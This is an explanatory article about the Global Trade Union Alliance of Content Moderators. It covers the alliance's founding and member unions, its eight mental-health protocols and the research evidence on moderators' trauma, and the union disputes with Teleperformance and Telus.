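# The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators

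## What the alliance is, how it was formed and who belongs to it

The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators is an international network of national trade unions. It organises people who review harmful material for platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, most of whom work for outsourcing firms rather than the platforms. Workers from nine countries launched it in Nairobi on 30 April 2025 with the backing of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions. Most public information about the alliance comes from UNI.

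### Who moderators work for

Content moderators review material that users post and decide whether it breaks a platform's rules. They work through a queue of posts or videos, usually with a quota for how many to review in a given time. Some of the material shows killings, torture or the abuse of children. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many people do this work. Kıvanç Eliaçık, a Turkish trade unionist, wrote in Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union* that the platforms rarely disclose the number or the firms they use. A Thomson Reuters Foundation report in BusinessWorld in 2025 put the number at tens of thousands worldwide.

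Each of these jobs normally involves two companies, the technology company that buys the moderation (the client) and the outsourcing firm that sells it. According to UNI Global Union's June 2025 report *The People Behind the Screens*, the client largely determines the training, review policies, software and performance measures. The outsourcing firm hires, pays and dismisses the moderators. UNI lists Alphabet, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and X as the biggest clients, and Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance among the outsourcing firms. Teleperformance has about 490,000 workers and Concentrix about 450,000, though moderation is only one of the services these firms sell.

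Under this arrangement, a moderator's manager may have no power to resolve a complaint, or may claim to have none. A Telus worker from Türkiye, who used the pseudonym Özlem for fear of retaliation, gave an example at the alliance's launch. She said that when she and her colleagues objected to what they had to watch, managers answered that "these are the conditions TikTok, the client, requires".

The client can also end many jobs without dismissing anyone itself, by ending its contract with an outsourcing firm. BusinessWorld reported that 2,000 workers in Barcelona went home in April 2025 after Meta cut a contract with Telus; Meta said it had moved the work to other locations. A year later, the outsourcing firm Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta terminated a contract for moderation and data annotation, according to Nzomo (2026) in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs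 after Meta ends contract*. A firm can also leave moderators without work for long periods instead of laying them off. A former moderator in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch, for *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), that her employer, a large American outsourcing firm, had repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, with no stable income and no idea when work would resume.

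A Meta spokesperson told Context, for *Mental trauma* (2023), that the company requires its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" and regularly has independent auditors check that they do. If this is accurate, it supports part of UNI's case, because a client that sets and audits pay standards has a good deal of influence over the job. However, Meta has argued in the Kenyan courts that nobody can sue it there because it has no official presence in the country.

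A union in one country can therefore bargain with the local branch of an outsourcing firm without reaching the company that sets the pace of work. If the union pushes hard, the work may move elsewhere. UNI reports several cases in which moderators who raised concerns or tried to organise faced threats to move the contract. This is the main practical reason for wanting a cross-border organisation.

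### What UNI is and how a moderator joins

UNI is a global union federation, a body whose members are national unions in one group of industries rather than individual workers. UNI covers services, including telecommunications, media, finance, commerce and the post. According to the World Economic Forum's *Digital trust*, it serves over 20 million workers in more than 150 countries. It also negotiates global agreements, which are contracts with a multinational company on labour rights throughout that company. UNI signed one with Teleperformance in Paris on 1 December 2022, and that agreement comes up repeatedly in the alliance's history.

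Moderators take part in the alliance through national trade unions, as The Verge's *Content moderators are organizing against Big Tech* reported on the day of the launch. The alliance's parent works the same way. A moderator therefore has no obvious way to take part if no union in their country accepts moderators, or if the union cannot get legal recognition. The same problem had arisen in Kenya two years before the alliance was formed.

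### From the 2023 vote to the 2025 launch

In 2019, Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, and his co-workers made the first attempt in Nairobi to form a union. They called it the Alliance, but it is a different organisation from the later Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators. Motaung lost his job and had to leave Kenya. In 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, alleging irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support.

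Meanwhile, organisers elsewhere were trying to bring together moderators from different companies. On 9 and 10 March 2023, the German services union ver.di, the Berlin non-profit Superrr Lab and the British legal campaign group Foxglove helped hold a summit of moderators in Berlin. A co-host called it "the first step towards building an international network of moderators" in an announcement that Aspiration circulated.

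On 1 May 2023, Labour Day, moderators who had worked on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT met at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi and voted to register a union, the first for content moderators in Africa. Foxglove, in *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023), counted over 150 of them. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* put the number at 200 and reported that they came from the outsourcing firms Sama and Majorel and covered 14 African languages. Many risked little with their employer by organising, because more than 180 Facebook moderators in Kenya were already suing over the loss of their jobs that January.

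The new body was called the African Content Moderators Union. Richard Mathenge, a co-founder who had been a data annotator and team leader at Sama, wanted it to be an umbrella for tech workers across the continent, according to the biography accompanying his film *Data Workers Organizing* (2024). By October 2023 organisers put the membership at around 400. Most members were Kenyan, and the others came from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, Ethiopia and South Africa and worked in Nairobi. Some joined in secret. Mathenge explained to Context that many members were breadwinners who would struggle to find another job. Sama said it had "applauded the news" of the union and would happily engage with it.

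The union struggled to register in Kenya after the vote. Motaung was already complaining in October 2023 about how long the process took. *The Human Cost of AI*, a case study for which Henrique Motta of the Hertie School in Berlin interviewed key members, found that the union still had only an "unofficial status". A union without legal standing can campaign and support members but is in a poor position to make an employer bargain. Motta does credit the union with raising public awareness, influencing research and helping to set legal precedents. Oyange, an organiser, told Nonprofit Quarterly about a year after the vote that the announcement may have brought a slight improvement in one market for a while, but that conditions had since generally worsened, especially after Majorel merged with Teleperformance.

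More usefully for the unions, that merger also joined one of the firms whose moderators had voted in Nairobi to a company that had already promised UNI not to oppose organising. UNI also had an established affiliate in the country, the Communication Workers Union of Kenya (COWU). On 17 April 2025 UNI announced that COWU had signed a local agreement with Teleperformance to put the global one into effect. UNI Global Union's *Implementation agreement with Teleperformance in Kenya sets path for organizing* (2025) describes the local agreement as the result of several months of talks.

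Alongside COWU, UNI was running a project called Africa Tech Workers Rising. The project aimed to find and train leaders among the workers, who would then build unions, according to UNI's description for the Paris Peace Forum's *Africa Tech Workers Rising, Kenya* (2025). It focused on Nairobi, with a looser network around the continent, and its long-term aim was binding global standards for AI companies and their suppliers. In February 2025 one of its organisers, the former Facebook moderator Sonia Kgomo, went to the AI Action Summit in Paris to argue for living wages, safe conditions and union representation. In *We're the unseen force behind AI*, an account of her visit, UNI Global Union describes the project's constituency as moderators, data labellers, AI trainers "and others".

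The people and grievances behind the 2023 vote overlap with those behind the alliance, but the organisational link is less certain. UNI did not mention the African Content Moderators Union in its launch statement, where the only Kenyan union named is COWU.

The founding meeting took place in Nairobi in the last days of April 2025, around International Workers' Memorial Day on the 28th. UNI Global Union had announced in *#IWMD25* (2025) that it would bring moderators from around the world to the city for the first time. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation close to the Social Democrats, supported the gathering. UNI's launch statement, *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025), lists three tasks for the alliance: coordinating joint campaigns, researching occupational health and safety, and offering a global platform for bargaining with technology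 companies and their contractors. The third is the most ambitious, because it would bring technology companies into negotiations alongside the contractors that employ the moderators.

### Which unions belong

The Verge listed the founding countries as Ghana, Kenya, Türkiye, Poland, Colombia, Portugal, Morocco, Tunisia and the Philippines. UNI's launch statement mentions "workers from nine countries" but doesn't name the countries. In June 2025, UNI wrote instead that unions from nine countries had ratified the alliance's demands in Nairobi. There is no public list of those unions, so the membership has to be worked out country by country, and little information is available for most countries.

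The Kenyan member is the easiest to identify. It is very likely COWU, a UNI affiliate. COWU's general secretary, Benson Okwaro, spoke for the union at the launch and said it was organising "on the ground and alongside unions worldwide". UNI has not explicitly called COWU a member in anything it has published.

The Turkish member of the alliance could be Çağrı-İş, Sosyal-İş or both. Çağrı-İş, a union of call centre workers, had signed up 60 per cent of the staff at Telus in Türkiye, and in July 2024 it won authorisation from the labour ministry to bargain for them. Telus challenged this in court, and a bitter dispute over dismissals followed. UNI Global Union has backed Çağrı-İş throughout and called on Telus to recognise it, but this support does not establish that Çağrı-İş belongs to the alliance. In the same appeal, UNI describes the United Steelworkers of North America as its affiliate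 but does not use the word for Çağrı-İş. Eliaçık, who works for DİSK, the confederation to which Sosyal-İş belongs, calls Çağrı-İş an independent union and names Sosyal-İş as also active in the struggle at Telus.

The most likely member in Colombia is Utraclaro, though no public document identifies it as one. In April 2023 it signed an agreement with Teleperformance and UNI's regional organisation to apply the global agreement in the country, according to their joint statement, *Teleperformance, UNI Americas and Utraclaro have reached an agreement* (2023). UNI has since reported that Teleperformance's moderators in Colombia organised and obtained a collective agreement, but UNI did not name their union. The collective agreement would make them some of the best-protected moderators in the alliance.

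Less information is available about the other six countries. In Poland, Michał Szmagaj, a former Meta moderator, was helping workers to form a union when the alliance launched, so the Polish presence may have been an organising drive more than an established membership. UNI wrote in June 2025 that moderators in Portugal were organising "with national unions", but did not name them. Neither UNI nor the press has identified a union in Ghana, Morocco, Tunisia or the Philippines. Fear of reprisals explains why individual moderators from these countries speak anonymously, but it explains less well why the unions are unnamed, since a union that wants to bargain must eventually identify itself.

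The Verge also reported that unions from other countries, including Ireland and Germany, would probably join soon. Two natural candidates are UNI's Irish affiliate, the Communication Workers' Union (CWU), and Germany's ver.di, which helped to host the Berlin summit two years before the launch. A few weeks after the launch, CWU won recognition and bargaining rights for Teleperformance's staff in Ireland, all of whom work remotely, even though Irish law does not oblige an employer to recognise a union, according to CWU's *Global agreement in action* (2025). UNI has not publicly confirmed that either union has joined.

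The founding list did not include the United States, where most of the big clients are based. Benjamin Parton, who heads UNI's work in information and communications technology, told The Verge that not every union supporting moderators had been able to attend, and that UNI works closely with its American members "such as the CWA", the Communications Workers of America. His answer presents the CWA as a partner of UNI's on these questions but does not say it belongs to the alliance. It also suggests that the nine countries were listed because their representatives got to Nairobi, with little strategy behind the selection.

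### Since the launch

In its first public act, on 18 June 2025, the alliance called on technology companies to adopt eight protocols for safe moderation work. UNI Global Union's announcement, *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025), addressed TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI by name. Little public information about the organisation itself has appeared since. By December 2026, UNI had not announced members from a tenth country or listed any elected officers, separate staff or separate budget for the alliance. Apart from Okwaro and the moderators themselves, most of the people who speak publicly about the alliance hold posts at UNI.

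In March 2026 one of them, Ben Richards, took part in a United Nations webinar on AI and working conditions. Evgeniya Kleshcheva's UN News report on the webinar, *How AI is already reshaping working conditions*, said that UNI "is building a global alliance of content moderators". This suggests that UNI was still presenting the alliance as work in progress eleven months after the launch. The evidence is weak because it relies on one verb form in the reporter's paraphrase, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

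The alliance is easy to confuse with UNI's wider campaign, *Tech Workers Rising*, partly because the campaign's website features the alliance's eight protocols. The alliance is for content moderators, while the campaign also covers data labellers, who mark up text, images or video used to train AI systems, and other workers in the same supply chain. The African project is part of the wider campaign.

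Data Workers United, a separate network, launched online in late November 2026 with more than a hundred people attending, Ingo Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States are behind it, together with the Distributed AI Research Institute (a research collective) and Superrr, the non-profit that had worked with ver.di on the Berlin summit. It receives its funding from a philanthropic body in the network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Dachwitz does not mention UNI's alliance. Data Workers United brings together workers, researchers and activists directly, whereas the alliance admits moderators through their unions. The new network wants to support labour disputes, training and exchange, and hopes to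 hold a global congress in autumn 2027.

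## The eight protocols and the evidence behind them

The eight protocols are the alliance's most detailed account of what safe moderation would involve. UNI Global Union published them in *The People Behind the Screens*, along with the survey and interviews it used to write them. Because the clients largely control working conditions, UNI wants them to apply the protocols throughout their supply chains.

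| Protocol | Main terms |
|---|---|
| 1. Exposure | At most one hour of egregious content a day and five hours a week; rotation to other tasks; blurring, greyscale or excerpts; a change of queue on request, without penalty |
| 2. Productivity | No quotas for egregious content; realistic targets for everything else; evaluation by people; a right to contest algorithmic decisions |
| 3. Training | Trauma training in paid hours, before the work begins and every year after that; training for managers within two weeks of their start |
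| 4. Counselling | Support at any hour; independent therapists during paid hours; individual sessions of at least 45 minutes each month; access for at least 24 months after the contract ends |
| 5. Employment | Full-time permanent contracts; living wages; health insurance, paid leave and sick pay |
| 6. Safety committees | Worker representatives whom the workers themselves elect; regular audits |
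| 7. Migrant workers | Contracts in the worker's own language; help with permits at the employer's expense; housing independent of the employer |
| 8. Unions | Recognition without interference; collective bargaining |

UNI uses "egregious content" for violence, exploitation and abuse but does not define the term precisely or say who would decide what counts. Both the hourly cap and the ban on quotas depend on that decision.

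### The harms the protocols address

The first protocol responds to the way some firms distribute and repeat the worst material. Moderators told UNI that at certain companies, anyone who misjudged an item had to watch it again until they reached the correct decision. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit content to a single worker, believing that this person was best at it. The protocol's cap would rule that out, as would its right to change queues. That right goes further than the international labour convention UNI cites, because a moderator would only have to find the queue distressing. The convention protects workers who refuse a task because they believe it poses a serious and imminent danger to life or health.

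The second protocol is about pace. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled within a year, and that moderators could meet them only by skipping meals, rest and toilet breaks. At one site, moderators had to watch two streams of content at once. An evening-shift worker in Portugal reported handling three or four times as much content as some colleagues, because evenings had fewer staff and more content. UNI therefore wants safe staffing levels and a definition of working time that includes toilet breaks.

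The alliance also wants workers to be able to challenge automated decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal, with a representative and a fair appeal. *Engineered precarities* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, helps explain why. Software may assign tasks, measure speed and accuracy, and trigger warnings or removal from the job. Without a human manager, workers under strain may have nobody to ask for a lighter load, whereas workers at one firm an expert described to the researchers could ask a supervisor.

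Training and counselling are supposed to prevent harm or catch it early. Many moderators told UNI that they had only a basic orientation. One said the company therapist was "only there to assess if we're still fit to work". This explains why the fourth protocol requires therapists who are independent of management, perhaps working through the union. The 24 months of support after a contract ends are for trauma that appears late.

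Non-disclosure agreements make it harder for moderators to get help or complain. Firms often introduce them during initial training, and they routinely stop workers from reporting harm, according to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026). UNI would let companies use them to protect client content and proprietary information. The agreements could not cover safety, mental health, working conditions or organising, and trainers would have to explain this to new staff. This boundary may be hard to draw, because a moderator telling a doctor or labour inspector what caused the harm will probably have to describe a video, which is client content.

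The other protocols are mostly about dependence on the employer. Some migrant moderators rely on their employer for a work permit and also rent housing the company has chosen, so a complaint could put their job, home and right to stay in the country at risk. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks allegations against companies, says in *Europe* that it wrote to four outsourcing firms in April 2025 about conditions in Europe, including the intimidation of migrant workers. Permanent contracts and permits that do not depend on one employer would make it safer to complain. Elected committees and unions would give workers a way to enforce the other protocols.

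### Bonuses, breaks and blurring

An exposure cap or a blurring tool does little good if workers lose money by using it. Many of UNI's interviewees reported that productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) put the maximum at a quarter of total salary. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of research by the human rights organisation Equidem, gives bonuses of up to 70 per cent, and 72 per cent for one worker in Ghana. These maximums come from different countries and employers, so they can all be right, but they don't show what is typical. The Bureau also reported that the base wage for Meta's outsourced moderators in Ghana was £65 a month. Meta replied that its contractors have to pay moderators fairly.

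Suppose a moderator earns a base wage of $400 a month, plus a $400 bonus only if she averages 800 videos a day. She has 400 minutes of reviewing time per shift, or 30 seconds per video. If blurring adds three seconds to each video, she reviews about 727, misses the target by 9 per cent and loses the bonus, which is half her pay. She would also lose it by taking a half-hour break each day, because 370 minutes is enough for only 740 videos.

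The design of the bonus matters as well as its size. If the $400 fell in proportion to output, using the blurring tool would cost her about $36. Real schemes can be harsher. Eiffel Abedin, an investigator at Equidem, wrote in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) that workers sometimes lose their entire bonus for missing a target or taking sick leave. Equidem wants to limit bonuses to 25 per cent of total pay. The alliance's protocols set no such limit. They call for living wages but don't require the base wage alone to reach that level, so a firm could claim to comply while its moderators still depended on the bonus.

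Moderators interviewed by UNI said some platforms offered blurring, but they removed it when they had to label an image precisely, because they couldn't see enough detail and their scores fell. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), however, cites earlier experiments in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without making moderators less efficient. The results may differ because deciding to remove a post probably requires less detail than labelling it exactly under a long client policy. Two other moderators interviewed by UNI could switch off egregious content altogether, but they then received few or no tasks, and the firm treated them as inactive and did not pay them for that time.

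### What the workers' accounts can establish

UNI surveyed 206 moderators worldwide and interviewed over forty workers in six countries for the report. In the survey, 80.7 per cent said their employer needed to do more to support their mental health, and over 70 per cent handled "sexually explicit or violent content". Complaints about mental health were half as common among those who felt adequately trained.

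UNI has not published the survey questions or disclosed how it found the respondents, how many people declined, when the survey ran, or how the answers break down by country and employer. If the 206 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 80.7 per cent would be only about five points. Selection bias is a bigger concern than sample size, because unhappy moderators may have been more likely to answer a union's survey. Some respondents presumably skipped the question, since no whole number of people out of 206 gives 80.7 per cent.

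The training result is a correlation. Good training may well protect people, but an employer that trains its staff properly may also give them more breaks and lower quotas. Moderators who are already unwell may also judge their training more harshly. To separate these explanations, UNI would need to compare similar workers before and after training. It has not said how many respondents were in each group.

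Equidem collected similar but more detailed testimony. Its investigators engaged with 116 data workers and interviewed 113 of them between August and October 2024. The Altiorem summary places them in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, while Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) also lists Ghana. Of these workers, 42 were at firms working for Meta, 24 at firms working for ByteDance and 17 at firms working for OpenAI. They described insomnia, depression and suicidal thoughts, and some said supervisors had threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks a week.

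These interviews are good evidence that such practices exist, but not of how common they are. The group also included data labellers, so the findings are not about moderators alone. In a widely repeated claim, a Colombian moderator told Equidem that 700 to 1,000 cases a shift meant spending 7 to 12 seconds on each. An eight-hour shift would allow about 29 to 41 seconds per case, so either he spent much of the shift on something else or one of the numbers is wrong. UNI also drew on Equidem's work for its own report, so the two are not fully independent.

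Equidem asked the companies to respond to its findings, and their answers appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*. Meta said it requires contractors to provide trained practitioners on site around the clock. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Remotasks, a data-labelling platform, pointed to an anonymous hotline, and ByteDance did not respond.

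### What psychologists have measured

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) has the highest response rate. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international entertainment company, so their results depend much less on who chose to answer. Almost a quarter of respondents had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression.

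Moderators who saw distressing content every day had more distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it less often. People exposed weekly or monthly scored about the same as those exposed more rarely. This supports limits on exposure, but the alliance's cap of an hour a day, Monday to Friday, still allows daily exposure. If frequency causes the harm, long periods away from the worst queues might help more than a daily cap.

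*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) examined how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing material. The average was three hours among 166 moderators recruited mainly through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and 4.7 hours among 19 moderators in the Seattle area. In the first group, 25.9 per cent scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5 per cent above the cut-off for probable depression. Microsoft, one of the big clients, funded the research but had no role in the design or analysis.

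Both averages are far above the alliance's one-hour cap, yet hours of exposure did not reliably predict symptoms in either group. The researchers suggest that the range of hours was too narrow to reveal an effect, because most participants spent around four hours or less on such material. They call for studies of workplaces that change their exposure limits. There is no good evidence yet that one hour is the right threshold, or that two would be too many.

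In the Seattle group, the number of PTSD cases also depended heavily on the method. Five of the 19 moderators reached the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. The interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and in none of the 26 technology support workers and data labellers in the comparison group. Nobody assessed the moderators before they started moderating, so some differences between the groups may have existed already.

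The research supports the alliance's demand for independent counselling more clearly than its demand for more sessions. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. About 31 per cent had at least some worry about confidentiality, and they were more distressed. Unwell people may seek help more often, which could partly explain the weak result for counselling and hide a real benefit.

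Talking to others may also help. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes an earlier study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had told fewer others about their job had more severe symptoms in the international sample, but not in the Seattle sample. These findings tentatively support peer groups and looser non-disclosure agreements, though distress can also make people withdraw.

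The most relevant study on training is by Savio and colleagues, who work for the outsourcing firm TaskUs and followed 311 of its moderators through a resilience programme. Average secondary trauma scores stayed low and did not rise significantly over more than a year. Burnout became slightly worse, and resilience and job satisfaction fell a little. The study had no control group, and only 131 moderators remained at the last measurement. Some of the others may have left because the work was harming them. TaskUs had also screened all 311 psychologically before hiring them. The results count against the idea that every moderator steadily deteriorates, but they don't show that the programme kept trauma scores low.

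### The companies' replies and the 5 per cent figure

A Telus spokesperson told TIME's Perrigo (2025) that the company believes it already complies with all eight protocols, and estimated that disturbing material makes up less than 5 per cent of the TikTok content its moderators review. Accenture told him that its employees' wellbeing is a top priority, but did not claim to comply with the protocols. In Context's *'Bosses see us as machines'*, Meta again pointed to its audits of contractors. These check for the on-site support that Meta requires, so passing one would not show that a contractor had capped exposure or abolished quotas.

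Even if the 5 per cent figure is accurate, some moderators could be far above the cap. Suppose 100 moderators each work eight hours a day, and 5 per cent of their combined time, or 40 hours, goes on disturbing material. If the firm divides this work equally, each moderator spends 24 minutes a day on it, well within the alliance's limit. If the firm sends it all to five specialists, the average is still 5 per cent, but those five view disturbing material for all eight hours.

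Firms do concentrate distressing content on particular moderators. A Colombian moderator told UNI about a Facebook queue devoted to inappropriate interactions with children, and the team leader who gave one worker all the sexual content did the same thing informally. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 28.7 per cent of moderators met distressing content daily, while 44.4 per cent met it less than once a month or never. Telus's figure is also a share of content, which may differ from the share of time moderators spend on it. To support its claim of compliance, Telus would need to publish how many hours its most exposed moderators spend on disturbing content and how it defines "disturbing".

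Breaks show a similar gap between policy and experience. Telus told Perrigo that moderators must take at least 90 minutes of breaks in an eight-hour shift. Berfin Şirin Tunç, who moderated TikTok for Telus in Türkiye for a little over $4 an hour, said she had 150 minutes a week for "wellness breaks", or half an hour a day over five days. Both accounts can be true if the 90 minutes include meals and ordinary rest. Tunç also told Context that when moderators stayed away from their computers, a team leader would ask where they were and say that the queue was growing.

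### Paramedics, dispatchers and journalists

UNI argues that other professions already protect people from this kind of harm. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) explains that researchers also look to other professions, drawing on studies of dispatchers, journalists and social workers because there are few long-term studies of moderators.

The comparison supports rotation and the removal of quotas. According to UNI, some Canadian police and paramedic services rotate staff out of the most traumatic assignments after a set time. Emergency dispatchers in the United States and Germany have no productivity targets when they return after a critical incident. Editors at Reuters, the BBC and AFP can reassign journalists who cover distressing subjects. None of these examples includes an hourly limit, so they do not explain where the alliance's cap of one hour a day comes from.

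Moderation also differs from emergency work in ways that affect what support is suitable. Emergency services build much of their support around critical incidents, events that stand out from the rest of the work. A moderator on a bad queue may see dozens of such events in a shift, and it is unclear which should trigger help.

This is a particular problem for critical incident stress debriefing, which UNI lists among the protections for both first responders and dispatchers. Trained counsellors or peers lead workers through a structured discussion of what happened, usually within one to three days. A 2002 Cochrane review of randomised trials by Suzanna Rose and colleagues found no evidence that a single session prevents PTSD, and recommended ending compulsory debriefing of trauma victims. In 2018 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised against using psychologically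 focused debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD. Defenders can reply that the trials in the Cochrane review mostly tested individual sessions with direct victims, such as people hurt in accidents, whereas emergency services debrief in groups.

Even so, UNI's recommendation that the industry adopt "mandatory mental health debriefs" is one of the weaker parts of its report. The fourth protocol is more cautious. It would require companies to offer counselling, peer groups and help after critical incidents, but would not oblige moderators to talk through what they had seen.

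## How the alliance and its unions put pressure on employers and clients

When a union asks for a lower quota, the outsourcing firm can blame the client, and the client can reply that it does not employ the moderators. If the union wins a costly concession, the client can move the work to another country, and the outsourcing firm may be no more able than the union to stop it. Sama tried and failed to keep Meta's work before its layoffs in Nairobi in April 2026, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

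The economic case for a cross-border alliance is that a client has less reason to move jobs away from a union if workers elsewhere win the same improvements. Suppose a moderator costs the client $1,000 a month in either of two countries, and moving one job between them costs $2,400 in recruitment and training. Over a two-year contract, moving saves money only if the first country becomes over $100 a month more expensive than the second. If a union in the first country wins improvements worth $150 a month, the client would save $1,200 per job by moving. If unions in both countries win the same $150, moving saves nothing. This argument depends on there being few cheaper countries left, and an alliance in nine countries leaves many. The client may also be able to replace some moderators with software.

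Outsourcing firms can move moderation work even when it requires a particular language, as reviewing Turkish videos does, by bringing speakers of many languages to one cheap city. Teleperformance does this in Nairobi, where it recruits foreigners for their languages, according to a Radio France Internationale (RFI) report in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

### The Teleperformance agreement

The unions' best results have come through the global agreement that UNI and Teleperformance signed in December 2022. At the time, it covered all 440,000 of the company's employees, in 88 countries. The two announced commitments on union rights, collective bargaining, health and safety, workplace monitoring and content moderation.

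UNI had been pressing Teleperformance for years. In July 2019 it joined a formal notice accusing the company of neglecting its duties under a French human rights law (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *France*, 2019). During the Covid-19 pandemic it complained to the Point de contact national français, the French body that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The body concluded that Teleperformance's health measures broadly met the guidelines, but recommended that the company do more to respect the right to organise and bargain. UNI and Teleperformance did not reach a settlement.

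In November 2022 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) and TIME reported on low pay, surveillance and traumatic work among Teleperformance's TikTok moderators in Colombia. The country's labour vice-minister opened an investigation, and the company's shares fell by a third in a day, according to TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs ‘historic agreement’ allowing Colombian workers to unionise*. Teleperformance signed the global agreement within weeks. The timing suggests that investors' alarm mattered more than the earlier complaints, though those may have contributed.

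Unions in at least four countries have since signed local agreements to apply the global one. The details below come from TBIJ (Colombia), UNI Europa's *UNI and Teleperformance move forward with global agreement in Romania* (Romania), UNI Global Union (Kenya) and CWU (Ireland).

| Country and date | Union | What Teleperformance agreed to | Workers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, April 2023 | Utraclaro | Freedom to join a union; access to workplaces; regular contact with management | About 40,000, including TikTok moderators |
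| Romania, May 2023 | SITT | Neutrality; access to new and remote staff; a monthly union newsletter | About 1,800, whom the union calls call-centre workers |
| Kenya, 17 April 2025 | COWU | Recognition; access; neutrality; sharing of information; a joint committee | "Frontline workers", with no separate mention of moderators |
| Ireland, 25 April 2025 | CWU | Recognition; access; neutrality; bargaining once 40 per cent of staff have joined | All staff, with no separate mention of moderators |

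These agreements mainly let a union recruit without the company working against it. They do not set pay, quotas or exposure limits, which the union must still win. Colombia is the only one of the four where UNI has reported that moderators later obtained a collective agreement. All four predate the alliance's launch on 30 April 2025, so UNI and the national unions deserve the credit.

There are signs that Teleperformance's agreement with COWU is not protecting moderators in Kenya well. Several Teleperformance workers in Nairobi said the company did not renew their contracts after they joined collective protests about their conditions, according to *Mise en demeure de Teleperformance sur le devoir de vigilance* (2026) by CGT-FAPT, a French postal and telecommunications union. The protests followed the death of a colleague, Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, in 2025. CGT-FAPT does not date the non-renewals,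 so some may have come before the agreement. Teleperformance did not respond to RFI's questions.

The global agreement has expired. In July 2026 the chief financial officers of New York City and New York State and the treasurer of Illinois wrote to Teleperformance's new chief executive on behalf of public shareholders. They understood that renewal was unresolved, largely because the parties disagreed over whether the agreement would apply in the United States (New York City Comptroller, *Letter to Teleperformance from Financial Officers re*, 2026). The immediate dispute concerns interpreters at a subsidiary, LanguageLine Solutions, who want to join the Communications Workers of America. NABET-CWA's *Lawmakers Express Serious Concerns Over Labor Violations at Teleperformance* reports that 72 Democrats in the House of Representatives have urged the company to honour the agreement there.

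The officials' letter puts some pressure on LanguageLine because the company relies heavily on public-sector clients. The officials warned that labour unrest could damage its position when those contracts come up for renewal. The situation is awkward for moderators because a disagreement about American interpreters is holding up the agreement that unions in Kenya and Colombia rely on. It is unclear how far those unions' local agreements would bind the company without it.

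### Telus Digital in Türkiye

UNI has no comparable agreement with Telus Digital. In Türkiye, Telus resisted by challenging Çağrı-İş's authorisation in court, which prevented bargaining from starting. UNI Europa's *TikTok workers sue Telus for being fired, investigation reveals* warned that the case could take years and weaken support for the union. One worker, under the pseudonym Ülkü, said it had already "caused a lot of workers to lose hope", according to TBIJ's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025).

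Part of the dispute is about which industry the moderators belong to. Turkish unions can represent workers only in their own branch of industry, and Çağrı-İş organises in communications. Telus argued that call-centre staff should be classified as office workers. Eliaçık wrote in Labor Notes that Türkiye's top administrative court upheld this reclassification, and that office workers have no right to union representation. The second claim seems too strong, since Sosyal-İş, an affiliate of his own confederation, organises office workers. More likely, Çağrı-İş lost its standing and another union would have to recruit the same workers again.

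Meanwhile, Telus dismissed 15 union supporters and, in March 2025, roughly 30 more workers, some of whom supported the union, according to Çağrı-İş's account in UNI Europa's *New firings at Telus in Türkiye renew calls to stop union busting*. Fifteen workers have sued. One of them, Deniz (also a pseudonym), had helped to organise protests and lost her job after attending one. Her termination letter cited a reduction in her department. Ülkü was told he was a low performer, but he said he had never received a warning or been on an improvement plan.

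Telus told TBIJ that the reasons for the dismissals were documented misconduct, poor performance or job cuts, including one case of vandalism and one of threatening statements. It later told Context that the labour ministry had found in a May 2025 report that the dismissals were based on performance, and that nobody could conclude from the report that they were related to the union. The ministry did not respond to Context. Even in Telus's summary, the second point leaves open whether union activity played a part. Telus requires moderators to reach 94 per cent accuracy, so it should be possible to tell from its records whether the people it dismissed had performed worse than those it kept.

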